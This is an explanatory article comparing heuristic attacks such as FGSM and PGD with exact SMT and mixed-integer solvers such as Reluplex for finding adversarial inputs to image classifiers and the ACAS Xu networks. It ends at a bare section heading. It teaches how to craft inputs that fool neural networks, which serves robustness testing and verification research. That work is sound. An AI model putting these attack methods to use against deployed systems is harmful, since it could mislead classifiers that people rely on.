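# Heuristic search versus SMT solvers for finding adversarial inputs to neural networks: success rate, cost, scale and guarantees

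## The problem and the two ways of searching

A neural network can classify an image correctly but misclassify a slightly altered copy, which is called an adversarial input. Networks that process speech, text or sensor readings have the same weakness, but most of the examples below are images because they are the easiest to visualize.

Researchers look for adversarial inputs in two ways. One is to write the network and the permitted changes as a logical formula and give it to an exact solver. The best-known kind is the SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, which decides whether a formula over numbers has a solution. If an exact solver finishes without finding an adversarial input, that proves none exists among the permitted changes. The other way is heuristic search, which uses rules of thumb to choose promising inputs and tries them until one fools the network or time runs out. Heuristic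 search is often faster when an adversarial input exists, but a failed search doesn't prove that there is none.

### What the network computes

The networks in question are mostly feed-forward classifiers. Numbers enter at one end, pass through a series of layers and come out as one score per class. For an image, the numbers at the entrance are the pixel values, usually scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Each layer consists of neurons. As Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, set it out, a neuron multiplies each output v of the previous layer by a weight w, adds up the results and adds a constant b, its bias:

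u = b + w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … 

Training fixes the weights and biases, and they stay fixed while anyone searches for adversarial inputs. Only the input varies.

In the layers between input and output, the neuron then applies a function to u, usually ReLU, or max(0, u), which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A ReLU neuron is active when u is positive and inactive otherwise. The last layer has no ReLU. Its sums are the class scores, and the class with the highest score is the network's output class.

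ReLU makes a network compute different linear functions in different regions of its input space. Without it, the network would be a single linear function, and finding its worst input would be easy. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* (Stargalla, Hertrich and Reichman, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The network has two inputs, x and y, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. The first hidden layer computes x, y and −y, then applies ReLU to get p, q and r. The second computes q − p − r, q and r, then applies ReLU to each. The output is the first of these results minus the second plus the third.

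For x = 1 and y = 2, the sums in the first layer are 1, 2 and −2, which ReLU turns into 1, 2 and 0. The second layer also gives 1, 2 and 0, and the output is 1 − 2 + 0 = −1. In each layer the first two neurons are active and the third is inactive. This list of which neurons are active is the input's activation pattern. Every input with x > 0 and y > x has the same pattern, and its output is −x. Other inputs have different patterns, and the formula for their output may differ too. Six neurons could be active or inactive in 64 combinations, but only seven patterns occur in this network.

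Within one activation pattern, the network is an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). Both ways of searching use this, and much of the problem's difficulty comes from the number of patterns in a large network.

A search needs one number from the network, the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. The network is right when the margin is positive and wrong when it is negative. A margin close to zero suggests that altering the input a little more might change the network's answer.

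### Which changes count

A search for adversarial inputs needs a perturbation region, the set of changed inputs that the search may use. Without one, the search could turn a picture of a 7 into a picture of a 1, and "1" would then be the right answer. The person setting up the search chooses the region. In *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) state the assumption behind this choice, that every point in the region should look to a human observer like a member of the same class. No solver checks that assumption, so if the region is too large, the network's answer will not be wrong for some of the inputs counted as errors.

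The most common kind of region limits how far an input may be from the original. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images. Each pixel's value may rise or fall by at most 0.05, independently of the others. An MNIST image has 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, so the region is a small box in 784 dimensions with the original image at its centre.

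An n-pixel attack, by contrast, may change only n pixels, each to any legal value. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) studies the smallest case, n = 1. In its example of a three-pixel image, the one-pixel region is three perpendicular lines that cross at the original image, and the two-pixel region is three planes. In the paper's experiments, a heuristic search found a successful one-pixel change for between 22.6% and 35.2% of the images tried from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, depending on the network. Those figures are for networks of 2017, and the search's failure on the other images does not prove that no successful change exists for them.

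Exact methods have since reached regions of this kind, at least for small networks. *FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) proves for many images that no change of up to five pixels alters the network's answer. This is hard because there are about 2.4 × 10¹² ways to choose five pixels from a 28 × 28 image, and with 256 grey levels per pixel that makes more than 10²⁴ different images. That is too many to run through the network one by one, so a proof has to cover huge numbers of images at once, while a heuristic has to guess which ones to try.

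### A yes-or-no question

The problem is then to determine whether the region contains an input with a negative margin.

*Efficiently Finding Adversarial Examples with DNN Preprocessing* (Chauhan, Afzal and colleagues, 2022) works through a toy case with four input numbers and two classes. The original input is (0.6, −1.9, −0.7, −1), and each number may move by up to 0.5. The network gives the correct class a score of 4.6 and the other class −0.25, a margin of 4.85. The first candidate, (0.1, −1.4, −0.2, −1.5), changes the scores to 1.1 and 1, so the network is still right by 0.1. The next candidate changes only the first number, to 0.85, and the scores become 1.1 and 1.75. The margin is now −0.65 and all four numbers are within their limits, so this candidate is an adversarial input.

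Tools for this work have a common language for putting the question, which Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, define formally. A query lists conditions on the network's inputs and outputs, and it is satisfiable if some input meets all of them together. For an adversarial input the conditions are that the input lies in the region and that some wrong class scores at least as high as the correct one. (The query thus counts an exact tie as a failure, a detail that seldom matters.) Since the query describes the failure, "satisfiable" is the bad news. A tool can return three answers:

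- **SAT**: an adversarial input exists, and here it is.
- **UNSAT**: the region contains none.
- **Unknown**: the tool could not decide, often because it ran out of time.

The same form covers more than robustness to small changes. *Reducing DNN Properties to Enable Falsification with Adversarial Attacks* (Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, 2021) uses the example of DroNet, a network that steers a small drone by its camera. A rule for DroNet might be that whenever it puts the probability of a collision at 0.1 or less, it keeps the steering angle within 5 degrees. An input that breaks such a rule is a counterexample, and an adversarial input is a counterexample to the rule that the class must not change.

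Here is what each method can return.

| Situation | Exact solver | Heuristic search |
|---|---|---|
| An adversarial input exists | SAT, with the input, given enough time | SAT, with the input, if the search happens on one; otherwise unknown |
| No adversarial input exists | UNSAT, given enough time | Unknown, however long it runs |

The condition "given enough time" in the middle column is important. According to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), networks of more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. An exact solver that hits its time limit returns "unknown", so its user has spent the computing time without getting a guarantee.

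### Sound, complete, verifier, falsifier

A verifier is built to prove that a property of a network holds, and many can also return a counterexample when the property fails. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) calls a verifier sound if every property it declares true is true, so a sound verifier's UNSAT answers are always correct. A method is complete if, given enough time, it decides every query.

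A verifier can be sound without being complete. Suppose a tool calculates a lower bound on the score for "7" and an upper bound on the score for "1" across all images in the ±0.05 box around the 7. If the lower bound for "7" is above the upper bound for "1", the network can't classify any image in the box as a 1, and the same comparison for the other eight digits completes the proof. But the bounds may be loose, so an overlap doesn't prove that an adversarial input exists, and the tool has to return "unknown". Boumazouza and colleagues use bounds like these because exact methods quickly become impractical on realistic networks.

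A falsifier looks for counterexamples but never proves that none exist. DNNF, by Shriver, Elbaum and Dwyer, was a pure falsifier entered in the 2021 edition of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* (2021) notes that DNNF will not prove that a property holds. Attacks from machine learning are also falsifiers, even if they are not called that.

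The literature also uses "sound" in a second sense. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (2021) describes a falsifier as "sound but incomplete", meaning that every counterexample it returns is genuine. This is a much weaker guarantee than a sound proof, and almost any search can provide it by checking its result before reporting it. From here on, "sound" refers only to proofs.

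A tool that uses a solver is not necessarily exact. Chauhan and colleagues' program calls Z3, a widely used SMT solver, but gives it only the first layer of the network and returns "unknown" if it has found nothing after 80 rounds. An exact method must account for the entire region. This program does not, so it belongs with the heuristics when comparing guarantees.

### Where the methods differ, and for whom it matters

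Whichever method finds an adversarial input, anyone can verify it by confirming that it lies in the region and running the network on it to check the scores.

VNN-COMP works on this principle. When tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation has to prove it by supplying an input that works (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*). This makes a SAT answer easy to check, except in borderline cases caused by rounding. Many solvers reason about exact real numbers, while computers run networks in floating-point arithmetic, which rounds, so a margin very close to zero can change sign between the solver's calculation and the real run. Earlier competitions let counterexamples miss the stated limits by a small tolerance. But the slightly larger region may contain an adversarial input when the original does not,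 so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026 the input has to lie exactly inside the original region, and the organisers compute the network's scores for that input in one fixed software environment.

An UNSAT answer has no such check because there is no input to run, so the user has to trust the verifier, which is itself a complicated program. Some verifiers therefore now also produce a proof that a separate program can check, although *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) counts only a handful of attempts so far and describes the proofs as extremely large.

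The choice between the methods matters only when the search finds no adversarial input, and how much it matters depends on who is searching. An attacker needs only one input that works, and can try another image if the search fails on the first. A tester is in a similar position, and can use each adversarial input the search finds to retrain the network or to help decide when a more dependable system should take over. Both value speed more than proof, and an "unknown" result does them little harm.

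A certifier, by contrast, wants evidence that a network is safe. In aviation and the car industry, according to Huang and colleagues' survey, a manufacturer has to show an authority such as the European Aviation Safety Agency that a product behaves correctly before it goes into service. Huang and colleagues conclude that attack techniques cannot directly certify a network, because a failed attack gives no clear evidence of safety. Large-scale testing can support a safety case, they add, but without a provable guarantee.

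Exact solving came from software verification, where engineers had long used solvers such as Z3 to prove programs free of certain faults. The heuristics came from machine-learning researchers who wanted to show that their own networks could be fooled. Shriver and colleagues proposed combining the two, using attacks to find violations and verifiers to prove the properties that hold.

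## How an exact solver searches, and why its cost grows

An exact solver works on a formula, so the first job is to rewrite the network as a list of conditions on numbers.

### From network to formula

Wu, Zeljić and colleagues, in *Efficient Neural Network Analysis with Sum-of-Infeasibilities*, set out the list for ReLU networks. It has a linear equation for every neuron's sum, a condition for every ReLU, and limits on the input and output. A network with one input x and two ReLU neurons is big enough to show each part. Its perturbation region is every x from 0 to 1, the original input is x = 0.5, and its margin is

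m = 1 − 4·ReLU(x − 0.6) − 6·ReLU(0.2 − x)

One neuron (the high neuron) is active when x is above 0.6, and the other (the low neuron) is active when x is below 0.2. At x = 0.5, neither is active and the margin is 1.

Let s and t stand for the two neurons' sums, and p and q for what ReLU makes of them. The formula then reads:

- s = x − 0.6 and t = 0.2 − x
- either s ≥ 0 and p = s, or s ≤ 0 and p = 0
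- either t ≥ 0 and q = t, or t ≤ 0 and q = 0
- m = 1 − 4p − 6q
- 0 ≤ x ≤ 1
- m < 0

A larger network makes the list longer but adds no new kinds of line. A 784-pixel image needs 784 pairs of limits, where this example has one, and a network with 300 ReLUs needs 300 either-or lines. With more than two classes, the last line also becomes an either-or, because any of the wrong classes might overtake the correct one.

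Only the either-or lines make the question hard. Without them, it is a linear program, which is a system of linear inequalities. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) notes that a computer can solve this in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

### Guess, check, learn, backtrack

Choosing one side of each either-or line amounts to choosing an activation pattern, and it leaves only linear conditions. The example has four combinations.

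| High neuron | Low neuron | Inputs with this pattern | Margin | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | 0.2 to 0.6 | 1 | none |
| active | inactive | 0.6 to 1 | 3.4 − 4x | x above 0.85 |
| inactive | active | 0 to 0.2 | 6x − 0.2 | x below 1/30, about 0.033 |
| active | active | none | – | – |

No x can be above 0.6 and below 0.2 at once, so the combination in the bottom row never occurs.

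A solver tries to reach an answer without filling in the whole table. Most SMT solvers divide the work between two programs. One handles the either-or choices, and the other, the theory solver, checks whether the linear conditions that follow from those choices have a solution. In the example, the solver might first guess that the high neuron is inactive, so p = 0, and then that the low neuron is inactive, so q = 0. The margin is now 1, which contradicts m < 0. The contradiction follows from p = 0 and q = 0 alone, so the solver adds the condition that at least one of the two neurons is active. It takes back its second guess and keeps the first, so the new condition forces the low neuron to be active. The linear conditions become x ≤ 0.2 and 6x − 0.2 < 0, and x = 0 satisfies both with a margin of −0.2. The solver returns SAT without examining any input above 0.6.

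With two neurons, the learned condition saves no work, because plain backtracking would have tried the same case next. It helps when many guesses are nested. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a solver that has made eight nested guesses and then reaches a contradiction that follows from guess five. The solver can immediately drop guesses eight, seven and six, because changing them would not remove the contradiction.

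This search works only if the solver can change the pattern. Suppose we add the conditions s ≤ 0 and t ≤ 0, which hold at the original input. They limit x to values between 0.2 and 0.6, where the margin is always 1, so the solver answers UNSAT after a single linear check. That answer is correct for the restricted problem, but the original problem still has adversarial inputs, such as x = 0.9, with a margin of −0.2, and x = 0.02, with a margin of −0.08.

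Restricted queries like these are attractive because they take so little compute. Katz and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Osbert Bastani and others, that considers only a neighbourhood of the original input small enough for every ReLU to keep its state. The DeepCheck attack also restricts its solver to the original input's activation pattern. An "UNSAT" result from such a tool covers only that pattern, which is one row of the table.

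### Reluplex: repair first, split later

In 2017, general-purpose solvers did badly on networks of even a few hundred neurons. When each ReLU was written as an either-or constraint, they tended to work through the cases one after another. Katz and colleagues built Reluplex to delay choosing between a ReLU's two cases for as long as possible.

Reluplex builds on the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a value for every variable, lets some values temporarily fall outside their limits, and repairs them one at a time. Reluplex treats ReLU in the same way. It stores a neuron's sum and its output as separate variables, and temporarily allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the sum.

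In the example, suppose the search begins at x = 0.5, where p and q are both 0, and aims for a margin of −0.1. The margin is 1, which is too high, so the program lowers it by raising p to 0.275. Now p doesn't match the high neuron's sum, which is still −0.1, so the program raises the sum to 0.275 as well. Because s = x − 0.6, x moves to 0.875. The low neuron's sum falls to −0.675, for which q = 0 is still right. All the values are now consistent, so the program has found an adversarial input, x = 0.875, without guessing the state of either neuron.

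The program could instead have repaired the pair by setting p back to 0, but this would have returned the margin to 1 and the search to its beginning. Wu and colleagues consider it a weakness of Reluplex that it can cycle between repairs in this way, and that only a split into cases breaks the cycle. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each neuron and, at the fifth, splits the search into two cases, one with the neuron active and one with it inactive. The search must end because the number of neurons is finite.

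Reluplex also tightens the limits on every variable as it searches, which often settles a neuron's state without a split. In the example, once the solver assumes the high neuron is active, x is at least 0.6. The low neuron's sum is then at most −0.4, so that neuron must be inactive. In larger networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs settled all the others.

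The Reluplex paper compares Reluplex with four SMT solvers (Z3, CVC4, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial program for linear and mixed-integer problems. Each solver had up to four hours for each of eight simple queries, all with the answer SAT, on two networks of 300 ReLUs each. Z3 and CVC4 solved none of the queries, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, in 2 to 93 seconds each. It was faster than the SMT solvers partly because it uses floating-point numbers, while they calculate with exact fractions, which is slower. Floating-point rounding errors could in principle make an answer from Reluplex wrong.

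### The same question as a mixed-integer program

Mixed-integer programming replaces each either-or line with a switch, a variable z that can only be 0 or 1. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017), the solver first computes the lowest and highest value each neuron's sum can take. For the high neuron these are −0.6 and 0.4, and its ReLU becomes four inequalities: p ≥ 0, p ≥ s, p ≤ 0.4z and p ≤ s + 0.6(1 − z). If z = 1, the second and fourth force p to equal s. If z = 0, the first and third force p to equal 0. The solver begins by letting z take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem linear, and tries z = 0 and z = 1 separately only where the relaxed answer doesn't settle the question. In the example it doesn't need to, because the relaxed margin is lowest at x = 1, where it is −0.6, and the network's true margin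 there is also −0.6.

Tighter limits on the sums make the search much faster. When Tjeng and colleagues computed the limits for all possible images instead of only the perturbation region, the average time per image on one MNIST network rose from 3.5 to 58 seconds. In the comparison above, Katz and colleagues gave Gurobi one very large constant in place of each neuron's real limits, which is probably part of why it did poorly. With tight limits, Tjeng and colleagues found the smallest adversarial change to MNIST images 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex, although they took Reluplex's times from another paper.

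### An early search on a grid

Huang and colleagues made a different early attempt at an exact attack in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, which appeared a few months before Reluplex. Their tool, DLV, uses Z3 and allows changes only in fixed steps, so it can exhaustively search a finite number of points instead of a continuous region.

Whether that amounts to a proof depends on the step size. In the one-input network, steps of 0.3 from the original input reach only 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 between 0 and 1. The margins there are 1, 1 and 0.2, so the search finds no change of class. Steps of 0.15 also reach x = 0.95, where the margin is −0.4. Huang and colleagues prove that their search is exhaustive for the whole region if every step is "minimal", which means roughly that no change of class can be missed between two neighbouring points. They also acknowledge that computing minimal steps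 is impractical.

DLV is meant to get round this by searching the network layer by layer. It begins with steps at one layer, then looks for finer steps at the next layer that together reproduce them, and repeats the search there. A small network that classifies points in a plane shows why this can help. At the input layer, DLV checked the point (3.59, 1.11) and eight neighbours one unit away in each direction, and all nine had the same class. At the first hidden layer, it used steps that corresponded to a finer and differently shaped set of inputs. One of those inputs had a different class, so the result at the input layer did not hold for the whole region.

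To handle large networks, DLV also groups the numbers in a layer into "features" and assumes that each can be searched independently. Searching two features of ten numbers each then takes on the order of 2 × 2¹⁰, or about 2,000, combinations instead of 2²⁰, about a million. DLV also changes only some of the numbers in a layer. On an MNIST network it worked with at most 150 of the 21,632 numbers in the first hidden layer and took up to several minutes to find an adversarial image. For CIFAR-10 photographs the time ranged from seconds to 20 minutes. On VGG16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, DLV found a change that made the network classify one street sign as a "bird house". It reported another sign safe after examining 20,000 of the roughly 3.2 million numbers in the second layer.

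These networks were far beyond what Reluplex could handle, but the "safe" verdicts also guarantee much less. Katz and colleagues object that an UNSAT answer from such a method holds only if the chosen points represent the infinitely many between them. Huang and colleagues had already argued that digital images are discrete, with 256 levels per colour. That is a fair defence of one-level steps at the input, but it does not cover coarser steps or a search that leaves most of a layer unchanged. The objection does not affect the adversarial images that DLV found.

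By 2018 both lines of work had run into limits. Sun, Wu and colleagues, several of whom had helped create DLV, wrote in *Concolic Testing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) that the number of states explodes in exhaustive layer-by-layer search, and that constraint solvers could handle only networks of hundreds of neurons.

### Why the worst case is so bad

A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of ReLU states, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰ for 300 ReLUs. A solver that split on every ReLU would have to solve a linear program for each combination, which no computer could do.

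Katz and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-complete, which is a strong reason to doubt that any method can avoid the explosion on every network. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which a "yes" comes with evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. The NP-complete problems are the hardest of these, because a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield such a method for every problem in NP, and nobody has found one.

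The proof turns a known NP-complete problem, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT puzzle has variables that can be true or false and a list of clauses, each made of three variables or their opposites. It asks whether some assignment makes at least one part of every clause true. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. A neuron can compute the opposite of a variable as 1 − x. For a clause with parts a, b and c, the network computes

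y = 1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + c))

If all three parts are 0, then y = 0. If at least one is 1, the ReLU gives 0 and y = 1. The last neuron adds up the y's. For a puzzle with 50 clauses, an input that brings this total to 50 solves the puzzle. A method that could quickly determine, for every network, whether any input reaches a given total would therefore also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

The network's inputs, however, can be any numbers between 0 and 1, and the construction needs exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues added a few neurons meant to exclude the values in between. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that these neurons excluded nothing, and replaced them with

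z = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. (Katz and colleagues repaired this part too, in a later version.) Sälzer and Lange found a second gap, in the argument that the problem belongs to NP at all. Katz and colleagues had offered the adversarial input itself as the evidence for a "yes". But an input is a list of real numbers, and nothing in their argument limited how many digits those numbers might need. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern instead. It takes one bit per ReLU to write down, and once the pattern is known, the rest is a linear program. The theorem survived, and the repaired proof makes it plain that the hard part is choosing the pattern.

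Later work shows that the problem remains hard even for several restricted kinds of network. Sälzer and Lange proved that it is still NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP) for networks with a single hidden layer and one output. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) finds that narrow layers alone do not make verification tractable. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) concludes that, for networks with few inputs, simple enumeration is close to the best possible in how its running time grows with the number of inputs. It adds that getting reasonable running times in practice requires heuristics.

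### What the worst case leaves open

Unless NP-complete problems can be solved quickly, these theorems rule out a method that is fast on every network. They don't establish how common hard networks are in practice. The networks in the proof have weights chosen by hand to encode logic puzzles, and people don't train networks to have that structure.

There is evidence that ordinary networks use only a sliver of the possible patterns. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, studied networks with random weights, as they are before training. When there are many more neurons than inputs, the average number of patterns is roughly at most

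(number of neurons)^(number of inputs) ÷ (number of inputs)!

For 300 neurons and five inputs, this gives about 2 × 10¹⁰ linear programs, which is still a great many but 80 orders of magnitude fewer than 2³⁰⁰.

The result helps much less with images, because the bound in their theorem goes back to 2ⁿ when a network has no more neurons than inputs, and even a small image has hundreds of inputs. Hanin and Rolnick trained networks on MNIST and counted patterns, but only on two-dimensional planes through the space of images. The count began near half the square of the number of neurons, which is about 1,800 for a network of 60 neurons, and changed little during training. The full 784-dimensional region around an image can contain far more patterns.

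A solver has to guess the states of only those neurons that can be either active or inactive within the perturbation region, and this is probably the better explanation of why exact methods work as often as they do. If the example's region ran from 0.4 to 0.6, both neurons would be inactive throughout, and the solver would have nothing to guess. Tjeng and colleagues call such neurons stable, and found that solving time depended much more on the number of unstable neurons than on the total number.

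Their clearest comparison is between two MNIST networks with the same architecture and 4,804 ReLUs each, tested with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The first was trained on adversarial images and had 546 unstable neurons on average, and the solver took 136 seconds per image. The second was trained to make robustness easy to prove and had 121 unstable neurons, and the solver took 3.5 seconds. For a network ten times as large, trained the same way as the second, 312 of 48,064 neurons were unstable and the solver took 46 seconds. Even 121 unstable neurons allow more than 10³⁶ combinations, but for at least half the images the solver did not need to explore any nodes of its search tree.

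So a network's size is a poor guide to solving time unless its training and the size of the region are also known. The largest network in the same experiments had 107,496 neurons, and the solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But that network had also been trained for provability, and it misclassified 73% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 test images. The result shows that exact solving can reach this size, but gives little evidence that it can do so for a network accurate enough to be useful.

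*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) argues that verification can remain hard after random noise is added to a network's parameters, so a slight change to the weights cannot be relied on to remove the hard cases. Theory does not yet connect this result to the measurements on trained networks, and the only way to learn how much computation a particular network requires is to run the solver.

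### Seconds to days: the ACAS Xu networks

The best-known early measurements come from ACAS Xu, a system for keeping drones from colliding with other aircraft. It originally chose its advice from a table of more than two gigabytes, which is large for certified aircraft hardware. As a possible replacement, engineers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advice (five possibilities) and the time until the two aircraft are no longer separated vertically (nine possibilities).

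Each network has five inputs: the distance to the other aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It has six hidden layers with a total of 300 ReLU neurons. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" and for weak or strong turns to the left or right, and the network recommends the option with the lowest score. The developers had already tested an earlier version of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation cannot rule out a fault between the tested points. The networks were a natural target for Reluplex because they had few inputs and neurons, and there was a serious reason to want proof.

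Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One is that if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching, the network never outputs "clear of conflict". Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks it applies to, in about 11 minutes each on average. Another is that one network outputs "clear of conflict" whenever the other aircraft is far enough away. Proving that took 180,288 seconds, just over two days, and 548,496 splits. A few queries never finished. These times are from 2017, for a proof-of-concept program.

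They also checked ordinary robustness, allowing each of the five inputs to change by up to δ. Here are the results for two of the five starting points.

| δ | Point 1 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | UNSAT, 57 s | UNSAT, 6 s |
| 0.025 | UNSAT, 609 s | UNSAT, 221 s |
| 0.05 | SAT, 24 s | UNSAT, 1,331 s |
| 0.075 | SAT, 239 s | UNSAT, 4,344 s |
| 0.1 | SAT, 135 s | UNSAT, 14,560 s |

At point 5, the region in the last row of the table is ten times as wide as in the first, and the proof takes over 2,000 times as long. A wider region leaves more neurons unstable, and the solver may have to split on each of them.

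For point 1, by contrast, the time climbs to 609 seconds and then drops to 24 seconds once the region is wide enough to contain an adversarial input. A solver can answer SAT as soon as it finds one adversarial input, but to answer UNSAT it has to rule out every case. In the one-input example, the SAT answer came from the second pattern the solver tried. The smaller region from 0.1 to 0.8 contains no adversarial input, so the solver must show that the margin stays positive both when the high neuron is active (the margin is at least 0.2) and when it is inactive (at least 0.4).

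The solver may still go through many empty cases before it reaches one with a solution and can stop. One ACAS Xu query took 11 hours to return SAT, with a counterexample that confirmed a fault already seen in simulations. On another property, Reluplex took an average of 39 minutes on each of the 35 networks that violated it, and less than eight minutes on the one network for which it proved the property. A heuristic is meant to reach the cases with solutions sooner, so it can save the most time on queries like these, where a counterexample exists but the solver is slow to find it.

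ACAS Xu is still used as a test. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), lists it among the regular benchmarks. The competition's rules limit the combined time for all the queries in a benchmark to six hours, and Reluplex once took eight times that long on a single proof. Both ways of writing the problem are also still in use. NeuralSAT, which took second place in 2025, guesses, learns from conflicts and backtracks like an SMT solver. The winner, α,β-CROWN, relies mainly on branch and bound with fast bounds, but Kaulen and colleagues note that it still uses mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

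## How heuristic search works, and how it misses

Most heuristic searches on neural networks follow the gradient to choose which input to try next. The gradient lists, for each number in the input, how fast the network's output changes as that number rises.

### One step: FGSM

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It starts at the original input x and takes a single step:

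x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x))

L is the loss, a measure of the network's error that training lowers and the attack raises. ∇L is its gradient, which gives the slope of the loss for each pixel. "Sign" turns each slope into +1, −1 or 0, and ε is the most any pixel may change. Every pixel with a nonzero slope therefore changes by ε, in whichever direction raises the loss. The attack can also use the margin m instead of the loss, with the sign reversed because the aim is to lower m.

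Tiny changes to many pixels can add up to a large effect. Suppose a linear classifier's margin is a weighted sum of 784 pixels, every weight is 0.1 or −0.1, and each pixel may move by 0.05. If every pixel moves against its weight, the margin falls by 784 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 3.92. If each pixel moves up or down at random, most of the effects cancel and the margin typically changes by only about 0.14. This is why random noise rarely fools an image classifier that a gradient attack fools easily.

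FGSM raises a linear classifier's loss as much as any change in the region can. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to change each pixel by up to 0.25, which raised a linear classifier's error rate on 3s and 7s from 1.6% to 99%. A ReLU network is linear only within an activation pattern, so for most networks FGSM's single step only approximates the worst change. It still made one undefended network from 2014 misclassify 89.4% of MNIST test images. After training on such adversarial images, the same kind of network misclassified only 17.9% of them.

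FGSM fails on the one-input network from the previous section. Both neurons are inactive at x = 0.5, so the margin's slope there is zero. FGSM multiplies its step size by the sign of the slope, which is also zero, so x doesn't change.

### Many steps and many starts: PGD

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps in place of one large one. In Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the rule for each step is

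xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ)))

where α is the step size and Π moves any number that has left the perturbation region back to the nearest limit. The search can begin at a random point, and begin again elsewhere if it fails:

```
for each restart:
    x = a random point in the region
    for each step:
        x = x + α · sign(gradient of the loss at x)
        move x back into the region
        if the network is wrong at x, return x
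return "unknown"
```

In the one-input network, more steps don't help a search that starts at x = 0.5, because the slope there is zero. A random start often helps. From x = 0.7, the margin falls as x rises, so steps of 0.1 lead to 0.8 and then 0.9, where the margin is −0.2. From x = 0.1, the margin falls as x falls, and one step reaches x = 0, where the margin is also −0.2. A search that starts above 0.6 or below 0.2 succeeds, and one that starts between them doesn't move. One run from a random start therefore succeeds with probability 0.6, and five runs all fail only about 1% of the time.

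On real networks, too, restarts can matter more than steps. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports a CIFAR-10 network that kept 57.4% accuracy under a standard attack. Raising the number of steps to 100 lowered this only to 57.2%. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9% on a subset of 1,000 images. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that three random starts per image also made PGD more successful against vision transformers.

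To check whether PGD was missing much stronger adversarial inputs, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of a handful of MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The runs ended at points far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does, but conceded that their experiments didn't rule out isolated ones. The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. They had measured about 47% accuracy under attack, and a stronger set of attacks in 2020 lowered it to 44%. Accuracy fell much further on other networks, for reasons explained below.

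### What a step costs

A gradient step takes one forward pass, which computes the scores from the input, and one backward pass, which computes the slope of the loss with respect to each input number. In a fully connected network, each pass uses every weight about once, so doubling the number of weights roughly doubles the computation per step.

The computation needed for a gradient step doesn't depend on the number of possible activation patterns. The forward pass determines which neurons are active for the current input, and the backward pass computes the slope of the linear function for that pattern. A gradient step therefore deals with only one pattern, whereas an exact solver may have to work through a great many. This reduces the computation per step, but the slope gives no information about any other pattern. Fast steps are also consistent with the NP-completeness result, which leaves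 open how many steps a search would need before it could be sure of finding an adversarial input.

Attacks differ somewhat in how much compute they need. FAB, a gradient attack that looks for the smallest change to an input that causes a misclassification, needs two forward passes and one backward pass per step, according to *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019). *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, a widely used package of four attacks that combines FAB with two improved versions of PGD and a random search. With its standard settings, AutoAttack uses at most about 7,800 forward and 1,900 backward passes per image, even if all four attacks fail.

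### Ranking inputs by their influence

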